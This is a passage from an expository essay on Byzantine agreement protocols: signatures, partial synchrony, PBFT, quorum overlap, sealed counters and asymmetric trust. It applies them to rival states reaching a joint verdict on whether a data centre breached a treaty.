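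Old messages are another hazard. Suppose C honestly signed "no violation" last year and honestly signs "violation" this year. B can forward last year's message to A, who then sees two contradictory statements with valid signatures and concludes that C is a liar. Gong, Lincoln and Rushby describe this attack and others in *Byzantine Agreement with Authentication* (1995), and advise that signatures cover a case identifier and proof of freshness, such as a date or a counter. They also recommend a new key for any participant that returns after a fault, because it may have signed messages with future dates while faulty.

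The cryptography behind the signatures could fail too. *Juggernaut* (2024) points out that someone might break it at any time without announcing it, and that quantum computers may one day do so. Gong and colleagues respond to such doubts by adding signatures to the unsigned voting protocol. Their protocol works even with worthless signatures if there are few enough liars for the unsigned protocol, and it tolerates more liars if the signatures are secure. Four states that expect one liar could therefore still reach agreement if the signatures failed, but three states would depend entirely on them.

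### Agreeing on keys without trusting anyone

Distributing keys is itself a broadcast problem, because each state must send the same key to all the others. Without prior arrangements, the 3f + 1 rule applies to that step too, so states about to sign their first treaty seem to need an earlier agreement on keys.

Detectable agreement allows an attempt to fail, provided that all honest states know when it has. They either all complete the protocol or all abort. *Unconditional Byzantine Agreement and Multi-Party Computation Secure Against Dishonest Minorities from Scratch*, by Fitzi, Gisin and colleagues, achieves this when a majority of participants are honest. With three participants, one cheat can at worst force an abort.

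*Detectable Byzantine Agreement Secure Against Faulty Majorities* (Fitzi, Gottesman and colleagues, 2002) extended the result to any number of cheating states, with a procedure that states could follow when they found a treaty. The procedure assumes only that each pair of states has a communication line on which nobody can impersonate or cut off either of them.

1. Each state generates a pair of keys and sends its public key to every other state.
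2. Each state tells every other state which keys it received. It then marks the exchange "good" if all the copies match, and "bad" otherwise.
3. Each state sends its mark to the others by signed broadcast, using the keys it has just received. A state accepts the keys only if every mark, including its own, is "good". Otherwise it aborts.

Step 3 is safe even though it relies on keys that may be inconsistent. If one honest state marked the exchange "good", it saw matching copies from every other honest state. All the honest states therefore hold the same keys, so signed broadcast works and they all see the same marks. If no honest state marked it "good", each aborts because of its own mark. The procedure takes f + 3 rounds, or four rounds for three states with one liar.

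The ring proof, which rules out even weak agreement among three participants, covers only programs that make no random choices. It does not apply here because each state generates its key at random. Without that randomness, a liar could run B's program and obtain B's secret key.

One cheating state can still force the key exchange to abort, and because the early messages are unsigned, the others may not learn which state it was. This does little harm at the start of a treaty, since a state that wants no treaty can refuse to sign it. If the exchange succeeds, the honest states know that they hold the same keys, whatever the others intended, and later broadcasts tolerate any number of dishonest states as long as the keys stay secure.

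Aborting the key exchange would do more damage later than at the founding. A state whose key is still secure can announce a replacement by signed broadcast. If someone has stolen the key, the thief can announce a rival replacement with an equally valid signature. The states may then have to repeat the founding exchange, which any of them could block during a dispute. Treaty drafters could reduce this risk by having every state exchange several spare keys at the start and store them separately.

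## What if a state can delay or withhold messages?

Three states can cope with one liar if they sign their messages, but only while every message arrives by a known deadline. Governments miss deadlines for ordinary reasons, such as a failed line or a minister who has to approve the text, and a hostile state can jam a line or hold a courier at the border. Suppose C signs "violation" for A and "no violation" for B, and the line between A and B is down until after the deadline. A and B each record the verdict they received from C, so two honest states end up with contradictory records, although every signature is genuine.

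If the states treat anyone who misses a deadline as a liar, an attacker who can delay messages can choose who gets the blame. Castro and Liskov warn in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999) that an attacker can delay honest participants until the others exclude them as faulty, which is usually easier than taking control of one. A deadline that is too short also excludes honest states, even without an attacker. If it marks most of the honest states as faulty, the protocol's guarantees no longer cover them.

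### No deadline at all

Under the harshest assumption, called asynchrony, every message eventually arrives, but there is no limit on how long it can take. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol, meaning one that makes no random choices, can then guarantee a decision if even one participant may crash. This holds even when no participant lies, the network delivers every message intact, and only one participant has to decide.

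If B has not answered, A and C cannot tell whether it has crashed or is just slow. If it has crashed, they could wait for it forever. If it is slow, a decision made without it may clash with what B does next.

The proof has two steps. A position is "settled" if only one verdict can follow from it, and "open" if either verdict is still possible, depending on the order in which messages arrive.

1. Some starting position is open. Begin with three states that all find "no violation" and switch their verdicts to "violation" one at a time. By validity, the first position leads to "no violation" and the last to "violation". If every position were settled, two neighbouring positions would lead to opposite results while differing in only one state's verdict, say B's. But if B crashes before it sends anything, A and C see exactly the same messages in both positions and must reach the same result.
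2. The network can always deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the position open. Say that message is for B. If the claim were false, there would be a moment when delivering it immediately settled the result one way, and delivering it just after one other message settled it the other way. If the other message is for A or C, the order cannot matter, because no state can tell which of the two arrived first. If it is also for B, let B fall silent at that moment. A and C must eventually decide without B. But B may only be slow, and could still receive its messages in either order, so their decision would contradict one of the two results.

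The network can keep the states undecided forever by repeating the second step, even if it delivers every message and no state crashes. The possibility of a crash is enough, because it means the states cannot wait to hear from everyone.

Delays would rarely fall by chance in exactly the pattern that prevents agreement, and Fischer and colleagues do not claim that agreement is impossible in practice. They suggest more realistic assumptions about timing, or a weaker requirement that the protocol finish with probability 1. *Byzantine Consensus in Asynchronous Message-Passing Systems* (Correia, Veronese and colleagues, 2010) surveys protocols that meet the weaker requirement by tossing coins. The expected number of rounds is high if each participant tosses its own coin. A shared coin reduces it to a few but requires computationally demanding cryptography.

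Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that always finishes if a majority of participants are running at the start and none of them stops partway through. A state that never takes part is therefore easier to handle than one that takes part and then stops sending messages.

### Deadlines that hold eventually

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied systems that fall between having a known limit on message delays and having no limit. They define partial synchrony in two ways. In one, a limit exists but nobody knows what it is. In the other, the states know the limit, but it holds only from some unknown moment onwards. The second definition suits a treaty better, because ministries might normally answer within ten days, but a crisis could suspend that for months, and nobody could predict when normal service would return.

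A protocol for these conditions must never produce conflicting decisions, however long the crisis lasts, but it doesn't have to reach a decision until after the deadlines start to hold. It must prevent conflicts even before then because, whatever day two states announce opposite verdicts, the deadlines might not start to hold until the next day.

Dwork and colleagues proved that tolerating f liars then takes at least 3f + 1 participants, even with unforgeable signatures. We can see why three states cannot tolerate one liar by assuming they have a protocol that can and considering three cases.

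| Case | Honest states | The third state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and C, who both find "no violation" | B sends nothing | A decides "no violation", say within 30 days |
| 2 | B and C, who both find "violation" | A sends nothing | B decides "violation", say within 40 days |
| 3 | A, who finds "no violation", and B, who finds "violation" | C acts towards A as in case 1 and towards B as in case 2 | A and B decide differently |

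In case 3, messages between A and B take more than 40 days to arrive. Until they do, A receives exactly what it received in case 1, so it decides "no violation" by day 30. B receives what it received in case 2, so it decides "violation" by day 40. A cannot prevent this disagreement by waiting for B, because in case 1 B never answers and the protocol must still finish.

In case 3, C runs two copies of its own program with different starting verdicts and signs everything with its own key, so it forges nothing. Once the line recovers, A and B can compare messages and prove that C equivocated, but by then they have already announced opposite verdicts.

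As with unsigned messages, the result extends to any n from 3 to 3f by replacing the three states with three groups of at most f members. If participants can crash but never lie, 2f + 1 are enough. With only 2f, each half could mistake a slow connection for a crash of the other half and decide alone.

### Why quorums must overlap

The same bound follows from counting votes. With n participants and up to f liars, the quorum can be no larger than n − f, because the liars may never send their votes.

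Two quorums of n − f members share at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members. Up to f of the shared members may be liars who voted for both sides. To rule out conflicting decisions, the overlap must also contain an honest member, who votes only once. That requires n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

With three states and one liar, the quorum is two. A and C can form one quorum and B and C another, and they share only C, which could be the liar. With four states and one liar, the quorum is three, and any two quorums share at least two states, at least one of which is honest. With seven states and two liars, the quorum is five, and any two quorums share at least three states.

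### One decision among four states

Castro and Liskov used this arithmetic to build PBFT, a protocol fast enough for ordinary use. A file system they ran on it was only 3% slower than a standard one without Byzantine fault tolerance. PBFT keeps identical logs on several machines by having a leader propose each entry and the others check it. The machines take turns as leader, and each leader's term is called a view.

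For A, B, C and D, an entry could be a list of signed verdicts on the data centre, from which each state computes the same majority. The list can contain only three verdicts, since the leader cannot tell whether a missing fourth will arrive. At most one of the three is false, so if all the honest states found a violation, the majority is "violation". Correia and colleagues call this kind of goal vector consensus, which guarantees that at least f + 1 entries in the list come from honest participants.

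If A leads the first view and cooperates, a decision takes three phases:

1. In the pre-prepare phase, A gives the list a case number, signs it and sends it to B, C and D.
2. In the prepare phase, each of the other three checks the signatures. If it has not accepted a different list for that case in the same view, it sends everyone a signed "prepare" message. A state is prepared once it holds A's proposal and matching "prepare" messages from two of B, C and D, counting its own.
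3. In the commit phase, each prepared state sends everyone a signed "commit" message. A state that is itself prepared and holds three matching "commit" messages, counting its own, decides.

If no state drops out, this takes 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 messages. A cannot get two different lists prepared in the same view, because each would need the backing of three states, and at least one honest state would have to back both.

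But the data centre is A's, and A may prefer that nothing happens. Suppose B, C and D send A their verdicts and A does nothing. Each of the three has started a timer and, when it runs out, signs a call for a new leader. B, which is next in line, takes over once it holds three such calls, including its own. Each call carries proof of any list that its signer had prepared. B must attach the calls to its first proposal. If any call shows a prepared list, B must propose that list again. Otherwise it proposes a new one.

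The commit phase protects a decision made just before the leader changes. Without it, a state would decide as soon as it was prepared. B could receive A's list and D's "prepare" message, decide, and then lose its connection. If B's own "prepare" message never reached D, D would not be prepared, and A could hide what it knew. A, C and D could then move to a new leader and adopt a different list. With the commit phase, B decides only after three states say that they are prepared. At least two of them are honest, so any three calls for a new leader include one from an honest state with proof that it was prepared.

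In PBFT, timers control only when the leader changes. If the states set the timers too short, they may waste time replacing an honest leader, but they will not reach conflicting decisions. Castro (2001), in a thesis also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, notes that an attack on communications can stop replies while it lasts but never produces wrong ones.

PBFT needs the delays to end at some point. Castro and Liskov consider this likely in any real system where someone eventually repairs the network. Rival states have less reason to expect repairs, because a government that controls the cable between two others may prefer to leave it broken. If A stays silent, the verdict needs the votes of all three other states, so a blocked line between B and C could hold it up unless D passes on their signed messages.

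A leader that cooperates can still influence the verdict. If A and B find no violation while C and D find one, A can propose the verdicts of A, B and C and obtain "no violation". An honest D would accept that list because all three signatures are valid. The result satisfies validity because the honest states disagreed, but drafters may not want a suspected state to lead its own case.

### Separate limits for lies and silence

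The letter f has stood for two limits at once: how many faulty states can take part without causing conflicting decisions, and how many can take part without blocking a decision. The states can set these limits separately. Let t_s be the first, for safety, t_l the second, for liveness, and q the quorum. To guarantee a decision, q can be at most n − t_l. To prevent conflicting decisions, the overlap 2q − n must be greater than t_s, so q must be greater than (n + t_s)/2. A suitable quorum exists only if

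n > 2t_l + t_s.

Neu, Sridhar and colleagues give this derivation for blockchains in *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (2023) and call the limit a classic impossibility result. Setting both limits to f gives n > 3f again.

Blockchain papers usually use "safety" to mean only agreement, but a joint verdict must also satisfy validity. If the states take the majority of a list of q verdicts, the result is valid as long as q is more than twice the number of liars. Hirt, Kastrati and Liu-Zhang (2021), in *Multi-Threshold Asynchronous Reliable Broadcast and Consensus*, show that this limit applies generally. They require 2t_v + t_l < n, where t_v and t_l are the numbers of liars that validity and liveness can withstand.

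| States | Quorum | Faulty states that cannot block a decision (t_l) | Liars that cannot create conflicting records (t_s) | Liars that cannot overturn a finding shared by all honest states (t_v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The second row shows the unanimous rule from the data-centre example, under which any one state can block a decision. It keeps the records consistent even if two of the three states lie, because each record needs the honest state's signature. But two lying states can still outvote the honest one inside a record that all three have signed. The treaty could prevent this by requiring three matching verdicts, but then an honest disagreement about the evidence would also block the decision.

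With four states and a quorum of three, one faulty state cannot block or corrupt a decision. Adding a fifth state and raising the quorum to four protects the records even if two states lie. However, two states can still block every decision by refusing to vote, and two lying states can still compromise validity because they could fill half of a list of four.

Neu and colleagues expect some users, such as those making large payments, to put safety first, and others to keep as much liveness as they can. In favour of safety, they note that blocked decisions can resume once someone removes the faulty participants, whereas a single inconsistency is itself a failure. This argument is persuasive for payments, where a pause may do less harm than spending the same money twice. It is weaker for a treaty, because a state under suspicion gains from every month without a verdict, and no outside authority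 can remove that state.

The states do not all have to choose the same quorum. In Neu and colleagues' protocol, a participant never votes for a record that conflicts with the first one it confirmed, and each outside user decides how many votes to wait for. A customs office could stop chip shipments after three of four votes, while a government considering a harsher response could wait for all four.

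A protocol can also tolerate more liars when messages happen to meet their deadlines. *Multi-Threshold Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Momose and Ren, 2021) sets separate limits for safety and liveness, with and without reliable deadlines. One of its protocols stays safe with up to two thirds of the group lying while messages are on time. The limit is one third for safety when messages are late, and for liveness in either case. Among four states, two liars could not cause conflicting records while the deadlines held.

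If there are more liars than t_s, the states can still identify who caused a split from the signatures. With four states and a quorum of three, any two conflicting records approved in the same view must share at least two signers. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) uses such double signatures as proof of guilt in an automatic recovery procedure, partly because the participants may not accept any outside administrator as legitimate during an attack. In this procedure, the honest participants agree on whom to expel and which record to continue from. With two liars among four states, the record can split at most once.

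Recovery relies on a second, much longer deadline for delivering messages, which must hold around the time of the attack. This deadline could be the 30 days that envoys need to carry documents by hand. The procedure would then reverse only decisions from the previous 60 days, twice the deadline. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden also prove that without such a deadline, no protocol can limit how far back the reversals go.

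### Sealed counters

Another approach is to make equivocation physically impossible. Each state signs its messages with a sealed device that numbers them in sequence and never reuses a number. If C's device has signed "17: violation" for A, it will not sign "17: no violation" for B. C can still withhold message 17 from B, but B will notice the gap and refuse to process message 18 until 17 arrives.

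Any two quorums then need to share only one member, even a dishonest one, because it cannot vote both ways. With 2f + 1 states, quorums of f + 1 guarantee this overlap. Three states could therefore keep one consistent record and go on making decisions despite one liar, even if deadlines hold only eventually. A2M prevents conflicting votes with a sealed log, and TrInc reduces the device to little more than a counter and a key. MinBFT uses such a counter to run a protocol like PBFT with 2f + 1 participants and one phase fewer.

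Counters do not stop a state from sending everyone the same false verdict, so a joint verdict that satisfies validity still requires four states to tolerate one liar. Suppose three states have counters. A reports "no violation", B reports "violation" and C is silent. A and B must decide without C, which may be honest but slow. A must decide "no violation" because B may be lying and C may agree with A. Likewise, B must decide "violation" because A may be lying and C may agree with B. If A and B are both honest and C has crashed, they reach opposite verdicts.

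Clement and colleagues showed in 2012 that, without reliable deadlines, preventing equivocation does not reduce the number of participants needed unless recipients can also prove to others what they received, as signatures allow. Otherwise B could still misquote C to A. They also showed how to combine non-equivocation with such proof to convert any protocol that tolerates crashes into one that tolerates the same number of liars, without adding participants. Signatures alone are not enough, since C used only genuine ones in case 3.

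The main drawback of such components, according to Correia and colleagues, is that they must be tamper-proof. A company can reasonably assume this if its servers might be hacked only from a distance, but under a treaty C would keep the device on its own territory for years and could have a national laboratory work on it. If C extracted the signing key, it could send A and B different messages, both numbered 17, and divide them as in case 3. A and B would have no warning because they had stopped planning for equivocation. In 2025, researchers published attacks that extracted secret keys from widely used secure processors by physically tapping their memory connections. The state that manufactures the devices might not need to open one, because it could have kept copies of the keys.

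### The bounds by assumption

Each row gives the smallest group that can guarantee a decision despite f faulty members. Unless otherwise noted, the faulty members may lie.

| What the states can rely on | Smallest group | f = 1 | f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known deadlines, unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Known deadlines, signatures, recording one state's verdict | f + 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Known deadlines, signatures, joint verdict | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
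| Deadlines that hold eventually, members that crash but never lie | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Deadlines that hold eventually, with or without signatures | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Deadlines that hold eventually, signatures and counters that nobody can open, one consistent record but no validity | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Deadlines that hold eventually, signatures and counters that nobody can open, joint verdict | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |
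| No deadlines, random choices, a decision with probability 1 | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |
| No deadlines, no random choices, members that crash but never lie | No group is large enough | none | none |

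## Who counts as one participant?

The bounds so far count participants, but a state may not improve its position by connecting more machines. Suppose A, B and C exchange unsigned messages and each connects ten verifiers. A protocol for thirty participants can tolerate nine liars, because 30 is more than 3 × 9. But if C's government cheats, it can make all ten of its machines lie, and the protocol then guarantees nothing.

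### Thirty machines, three participants

With unsigned messages, no protocol can guarantee agreement among thirty verifiers split evenly among three ministries if all ten in one ministry lie. In their proof of the 3f + 1 rule, Lamport and colleagues had each of three generals simulate up to f others, and a ministry that runs ten verifiers does the same in practice. If the thirty machines could always agree despite those ten liars, three ministries could agree despite one liar, which is impossible.

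Giving the states unequal numbers of machines does not help either. No matter how three states divide the machines, at least one runs a third or more of them, and the protocol cannot tolerate a lie by that state. If A runs two machines and B and C run one each, the four machines can tolerate a lie by B or by C but not by A, so B and C have in effect agreed to trust A.

With signed messages and reliable deadlines, agreement is possible if a majority of participants are honest. But if each machine counts as a participant, a state that can add machines freely can become the majority by itself, which is called a Sybil attack. Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2026) note in *Symmetry all the way down* that consensus protocols for open networks usually limit such attacks by requiring participants to commit computing power or capital. A treaty has a fixed list of members, so it can give each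 state one vote.

Extra machines are still useful inside a state. Ten machines in one ministry can agree among themselves even if three break down or are hacked, which makes the ministry more reliable as a single participant.

### From a number to a list

Some states are more likely to lie together than others. Two military allies might well coordinate a false verdict, while two enemies probably would not. A single limit f on the number of liars does not capture this difference, because the protocol must survive any group of f liars.

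*Player Simulation and General Adversary Structures in Perfect Multiparty Computation* (Hirt and Maurer, 2000) replaces the limit on the number of faulty participants with a list of groups. Each group, called a suspect group here, is a set of participants who might all be faulty at once. The protocol must work whichever suspect group contains the faulty participants, even if every member of that group is faulty. It has no guarantee of working if the faulty participants do not all belong to one suspect group.

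Two conditions on the list take the place of the earlier bounds:

- Q3: no three suspect groups together include every participant.
- Q2: no two suspect groups together include every participant.

If the list contains every group of f participants, any three groups together include at most 3f participants, so Q3 becomes n > 3f. Similarly, Q2 becomes n > 2f, which means an honest majority.

Hirt and Maurer studied a broader task than agreement, in which participants jointly compute a result from inputs they keep secret. *Secure Protocols with Asymmetric Trust* (Damgård, Desmedt and colleagues, 2007) summarises the bounds for this task, which against liars requires Q2 if the participants hold agreed signing keys and Q3 if they don't. *Efficient Byzantine agreement secure against general adversaries* (Fitzi and Maurer, 1998) treats agreement itself, which is possible with unsigned messages if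 and only if Q3 holds. Earlier protocols for such lists generally needed work that grew exponentially with the number of participants. Fitzi and Maurer gave the first whose messages and computation grow much more slowly.

Q3 also applies when deadlines hold only eventually, because any two quorums must still share an honest member. If one quorum leaves out suspect group S and another leaves out suspect group T, they share only the states in neither group, so Q3 requires that no third suspect group can contain all of those states.

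### Five states and seven states

Suppose five states, A to E, sign the treaty, and B and C are allies. Tolerating any two liars would take seven states. But if the states fear only that B and C will lie together, or that one other state will lie alone, the suspect groups are B+C, A, D and E. Any three of these groups leave out at least one state, so Q3 holds. The five states count as four participants, which is enough to tolerate one liar or the allied pair. Without E, the three groups B+C, A and D would include every state, so Q3 would fail and the four states would count as only three participants.

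Suppose there are seven states, and F and G are allies. A protocol that tolerates any two liars covers a joint lie by F and G, but not one by F, G and a third state. If the states add those groups of three to the list of groups the protocol must tolerate, then three groups on the list, F+G+A, B+C and D+E, together include all seven states. Counting the allies as one participant leaves six, and tolerating two lying participants takes seven.

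A list can also protect a minority. If A, B, C and D form a known bloc among seven states, and E, F and G would each lie only alone, any three suspect groups include at most six states. E, F and G can therefore reach agreement even if the other four lie. A simple majority vote would not work, because the bloc has four of the seven votes. A suitable rule is to adopt a verdict if all the states that voted against it belong to one suspect group. If E, F and G find a violation and the bloc denies it, "violation" wins. Opposite verdicts cannot both win, because two suspect groups would then include every state, which Q2 rules out. If neither wins, the treaty's tie-break rule applies.

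This rule is politically difficult because the bloc would have to sign a treaty that describes its members as possible accomplices and gives their four votes less weight than three others. Damgård and colleagues similarly note that, under any common list, a party may have to consent to being completely untrusted. The list also depends on accurate information. In the five-state case, if D and E had a secret pact and lied together, the protocol would guarantee nothing. Discovering the pact would not restore the guarantee, since B+C, D+E and A together include all five states.

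### One supplier for several states

States can form a suspect group without being allies. Amores-Sesar and colleagues give a shared location, operating system or administrator as typical reasons participants might fail together. For a treaty, the obvious case is a shared supplier. Suppose B and C run their verifiers on chips from a company in A, and A's government can force the company to install a back door. A+B+C is then a suspect group, even if B and C are A's rivals and intend to follow the rules. If D and E are the only other states, three groups (A+B+C, D and E) include all five.

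Suppliers can also create overlapping groups, so it isn't always possible to merge each group into one participant and count again. For example, among seven states, a company in A might sell chips to B and C, while a company in D sells signing software to C and E. The groups are then A+B+C, C+D+E, F and G, with C in two of them. Any three groups leave out at least one state, so agreement is possible. If G then buys its chips from A, the groups A+B+C+G, C+D+E and F include all seven states, and agreement is no longer guaranteed, even though no state's intentions have changed.

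The table collects the cases so far for unsigned messages or deadlines that hold only eventually.

| States | Suspect groups | Left out by the three groups that include most | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B+C; A; D | nobody | no |
| 5 | B+C; A; D; E | one state | yes |
| 5 | A+B+C (A's chips); D; E | nobody | no |
| 7 | any two states | one state | yes |
| 7 | any two states; F+G with any third | nobody | no |
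| 7 | A+B+C+D; E; F; G | one state | yes |
| 7 | A+B+C; C+D+E; F; G | one state | yes |
| 7 | A+B+C+G; C+D+E; F | nobody | no |

With signatures and reliable deadlines, Q2 is enough, and the five states, three of which use A's chips, satisfy it. D and E could then reach a joint verdict even if A used its back door. B and C would have no such protection, even though they are honest, because the protocol treats them as faulty when A controls what their machines send.

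The risk also depends on which parts of a state's system the supplier can reach. If it can change only the analysis software, B's verifier may return a false verdict, but B's ministry still sends the same verdict to everyone, so the states can still reach agreement. If it can reach B's signing key, it can send A and D contradictory verdicts in B's name. States could therefore buy their signing devices from separate suppliers, even where they have to share a supplier for the rest. If one company's back door reached every state's signing device, every state would be in the same suspect group, and no protocol could guarantee agreement.

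### When states suspect different partners

A common list requires the states to agree on who might collude with whom, which rivals may find harder than agreeing on a cap. Damgård and colleagues let each participant keep its own list, an arrangement they call asymmetric trust. An honest participant is "foreseeing" if a suspect group on its list contains everyone who actually lied, and "naive" otherwise.

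They also give a condition, B3, for agreeing on what a sender said when messages are unsigned and meet their deadlines. For any two participants, one suspect group from each one's list, combined with a group that both suspect, must never include everyone.

Suppose there are five states, A to E. A suspects B and C of a secret pact, while B suspects A and D of one. Both also think that E might cheat alone. The groups B+C, A+D and E include all five states, so B3 fails. If there is also a sixth state, F, that nobody suspects of a pact, those three groups leave F out and B3 can hold. But a common list of A+D, B+C, E and F would then satisfy Q3 as well, so the states gain nothing here from keeping separate lists.

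Damgård and colleagues give an example in which separate lists of suspects seem to help. State A suspects only B, B suspects only C, and C suspects only A. A common list would have to contain all three states, so Q3 would fail. B3 holds because no group appears on two lists and the suspects of any two states never include both of those states. For example, A and B together suspect B and C, but not A. Three states therefore seem able to tolerate one liar without signatures.

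The result is weaker than it looks because it guarantees matching records only between two participants who both foresaw who would lie. If C lies, only B will have foreseen it, so A and B may end up with different records. The states could meet the definition just by phoning each other and writing down what they hear. B would correctly record what an honest A said, but A and B could still record different verdicts for C, as they did in the original data-centre case.

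In the weakest version of the model, the protocol guarantees nothing to a naive participant, meaning one whose assumptions about who might lie prove wrong. A stronger version, for which B3 is the exact condition, adds a guarantee that an honest naive participant can still get its own message through correctly to those who anticipated the liars.

### How one state's mistake affects another

*Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (Cachin and Tackmann, 2019) extends the idea to networks without deadlines. Each participant declares its own suspect groups, and everyone outside a given group forms a quorum for that participant. In the paper's five-participant example, put in treaty terms, A, B and D each expect at most one liar among the others. C fears that either A or B will collude with either D or E. E fears that B and D will collude.

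Suppose B and D do lie, which C and E had allowed for but A had not. A changes a verdict in the shared record from "no violation" to "violation" and waits for four confirmations, including its own. It gets them from itself, B, D and E, and considers the change complete, although its message has not yet reached C. C then consults the record. It still has the old verdict, and B and D report the same one, so C accepts it because C, B and D form one of its quorums. C reads an outdated verdict because A was wrong about who might lie, even though C was right.

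For this reason, Cachin and Tackmann's stronger guarantees need a guild, a set of foreseeing participants that contains a quorum for each of its members. The example has no guild because, although C and E both foresaw the liars, the only honest quorum available to either of them includes A.

*Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a finer measure of how far each participant can rely on others, called depth. Every honest participant has depth zero. A participant has depth one if every member of one of its quorums is honest, depth two if every member of one of its quorums has at least depth one, and so on. In the example, A has depth zero and C and E have depth one. No protocol can guarantee consensus at depth one. The best known protocol needs depth ten, and nobody knows how far that requirement can be lowered.

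The 2025 paper also shows that whenever a guild exists, the states can derive a common list that leaves nobody worse off and protects naive participants too. *Symmetry all the way down* extends this to every case where some participant has depth two. The states can build each common quorum by taking any participant's quorum, replacing each member with one of that member's own quorums, and merging the results. All the quorums that can be built this way form the common set. Consensus needs at least depth two, so whenever it is possible with separate lists, it is also possible with a common one.

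These two papers cover unsigned messages without deadlines. For states that have agreed keys and reliable deadlines, Damgård and colleagues similarly find that separate lists achieve exactly what one common list containing all their entries would. Negotiating a common list therefore does not reduce what the states can guarantee.

Having to reveal whom they suspect may harm participants. Damgård and colleagues do not see a problem here, since participants who negotiate a common list must discuss their suspicions anyway. Governments have more to lose, because a list that names an ally as a possible accomplice may damage the alliance, and an unexpected entry may reveal what an intelligence service knows. States could also lie about their suspicions or tell different partners different things. Amores-Sesar and colleagues leave open how to build a common list when participants know only their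 own lists.

### Letting each state choose its own quorums

The payment networks Stellar and Ripple let participants choose whom to trust without first agreeing on a list. In *The Stellar Consensus Protocol* (2015), Mazières calls each choice a quorum slice. In a technical specification of the protocol, Barry and colleagues (2018) describe a slice as a set of participants, including the one choosing it, that the chooser believes "collectively speaks for the whole network". A quorum is a set that contains at least one slice for each of its members.

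Suppose A chooses the slice A+B, B chooses B+C, and C chooses C+A. A and B alone are not a quorum, because B also needs C. The only quorum is all three states, so any one state can block agreement, as under the unanimous rule in the data-centre example.

Barry and colleagues report that safety requires any two quorums to still overlap despite the misbehaving participants, and that this overlap is enough to make Stellar's protocol safe. García-Pérez and Gotsman (2018) prove that a message eventually arrives, but only for certain "intact" participants, roughly those whose choices of partner have held up despite the faults.

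Quorums can fail to overlap even if everyone is honest. If A, D and E each choose the slice A+D+E, while B, C and F each choose B+C+F, the two quorums share no members. Losa, Gafni and Mazières (2019), in *Stellar Consensus by Instantiation*, show that such separate clusters can each stay in agreement and keep making decisions. Under a treaty, each camp could then unanimously issue its own official verdict on the data centre.

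Ripple's history shows how little freedom validators may have in practice to choose whose votes they consider. Each validator has a list of others whose votes it counts. According to Cachin and Tackmann, early work suggested that any two lists should overlap by at least 20%. A later analysis raised this to more than 40%, and a third put it at 90%. The third also found that the protocol could get stuck even when two lists overlapped by 99%, so in effect every validator needed the same list. Stellar drew a similar criticism from three researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, who found the structure of its slices to be "highly centralized". Mazières quotes them in a reply called *Safety vs. Liveness in the Stellar Network* (2019).

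### When each state trusts only itself

At the extreme, each state suspects that all the others may be lying together. A's list then has one group, everyone except A, and B's has everyone except B. Those two groups together include every state, so B3 fails. Damgård and colleagues prove that with at least three states and unsigned messages, even their weakest form of broadcast is impossible. Each state is a quorum by itself, and no two of these quorums overlap.

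Agreed keys and reliable deadlines restore one guarantee, that all honest states can hold the same record of what every state said. Signed broadcast provides this as long as no single suspect group includes every state, and none does, because each state trusts itself. The states can get the keys without trusting anyone by using the founding exchange described earlier, although any state can force it to abort.

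Computing a joint result from secret inputs requires Q2, so it remains impossible. Damgård and colleagues prove this with another simulation. If two suspect groups together include everyone, one person could play all the participants in one group and a second person could play the rest. The protocol would then let two people who distrust each other flip a fair coin by exchanging messages, which cryptographers have proved impossible. A joint verdict that satisfies validity is also impossible, for the same reason that signed voting needs an honest majority.

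The states can still adopt a joint verdict whenever all the signed verdicts in the common record agree. All honest states would see whether this had happened, and no state would be bound by a finding that its own verifier had not made. But one lying state could prevent a joint verdict even if every honest state had found a violation. Each state would then have to act on its own finding, with the signed record as evidence of what the others had claimed.

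Some tasks between two states also remain possible. Damgård and colleagues name secure communication and zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Both keep their full guarantees whoever else is dishonest, though they may need some initial setup. A could use such a proof to show B that A's signed meter readings total less than the cap, without disclosing the readings. B would not have to trust any state about the arithmetic, but it would still have to trust the meters.

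## Does agreement make the verdict true?

A working protocol gives every honest state the same verdict about the data centre. Only the validity condition restricts what that verdict can be, and it refers to what the honest states reported, not to what A's chips did. Whether the verdict is true therefore depends on the evidence and on the verifiers that analyse it.

### What each condition guarantees

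*On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) defines a validity condition as a function that takes a list of the honest participants and the value each one proposed, and returns the set of decisions the protocol may reach. The usual condition, which the paper calls strong validity, requires the protocol to decide on a value if every honest participant proposed it.

| Condition | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
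|---|---|---|
| Weak validity | If every state is honest and all find the same, that is the verdict | Everything, once one state lies |
| Strong validity | If all honest states find the same, that is the verdict | Any verdict, if honest states differ |
| Correct-proposal validity | At least one honest state proposed the verdict | Which honest finding wins, if they differ |
| External validity | The verdict passes a test that every state can run | Whether any honest state proposed it |

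With only two possible verdicts, strong validity and correct-proposal validity are equivalent. If the honest states agree, both conditions require the verdict to match their finding. If they differ, each verdict matches at least one honest state's finding, so both conditions allow either one.

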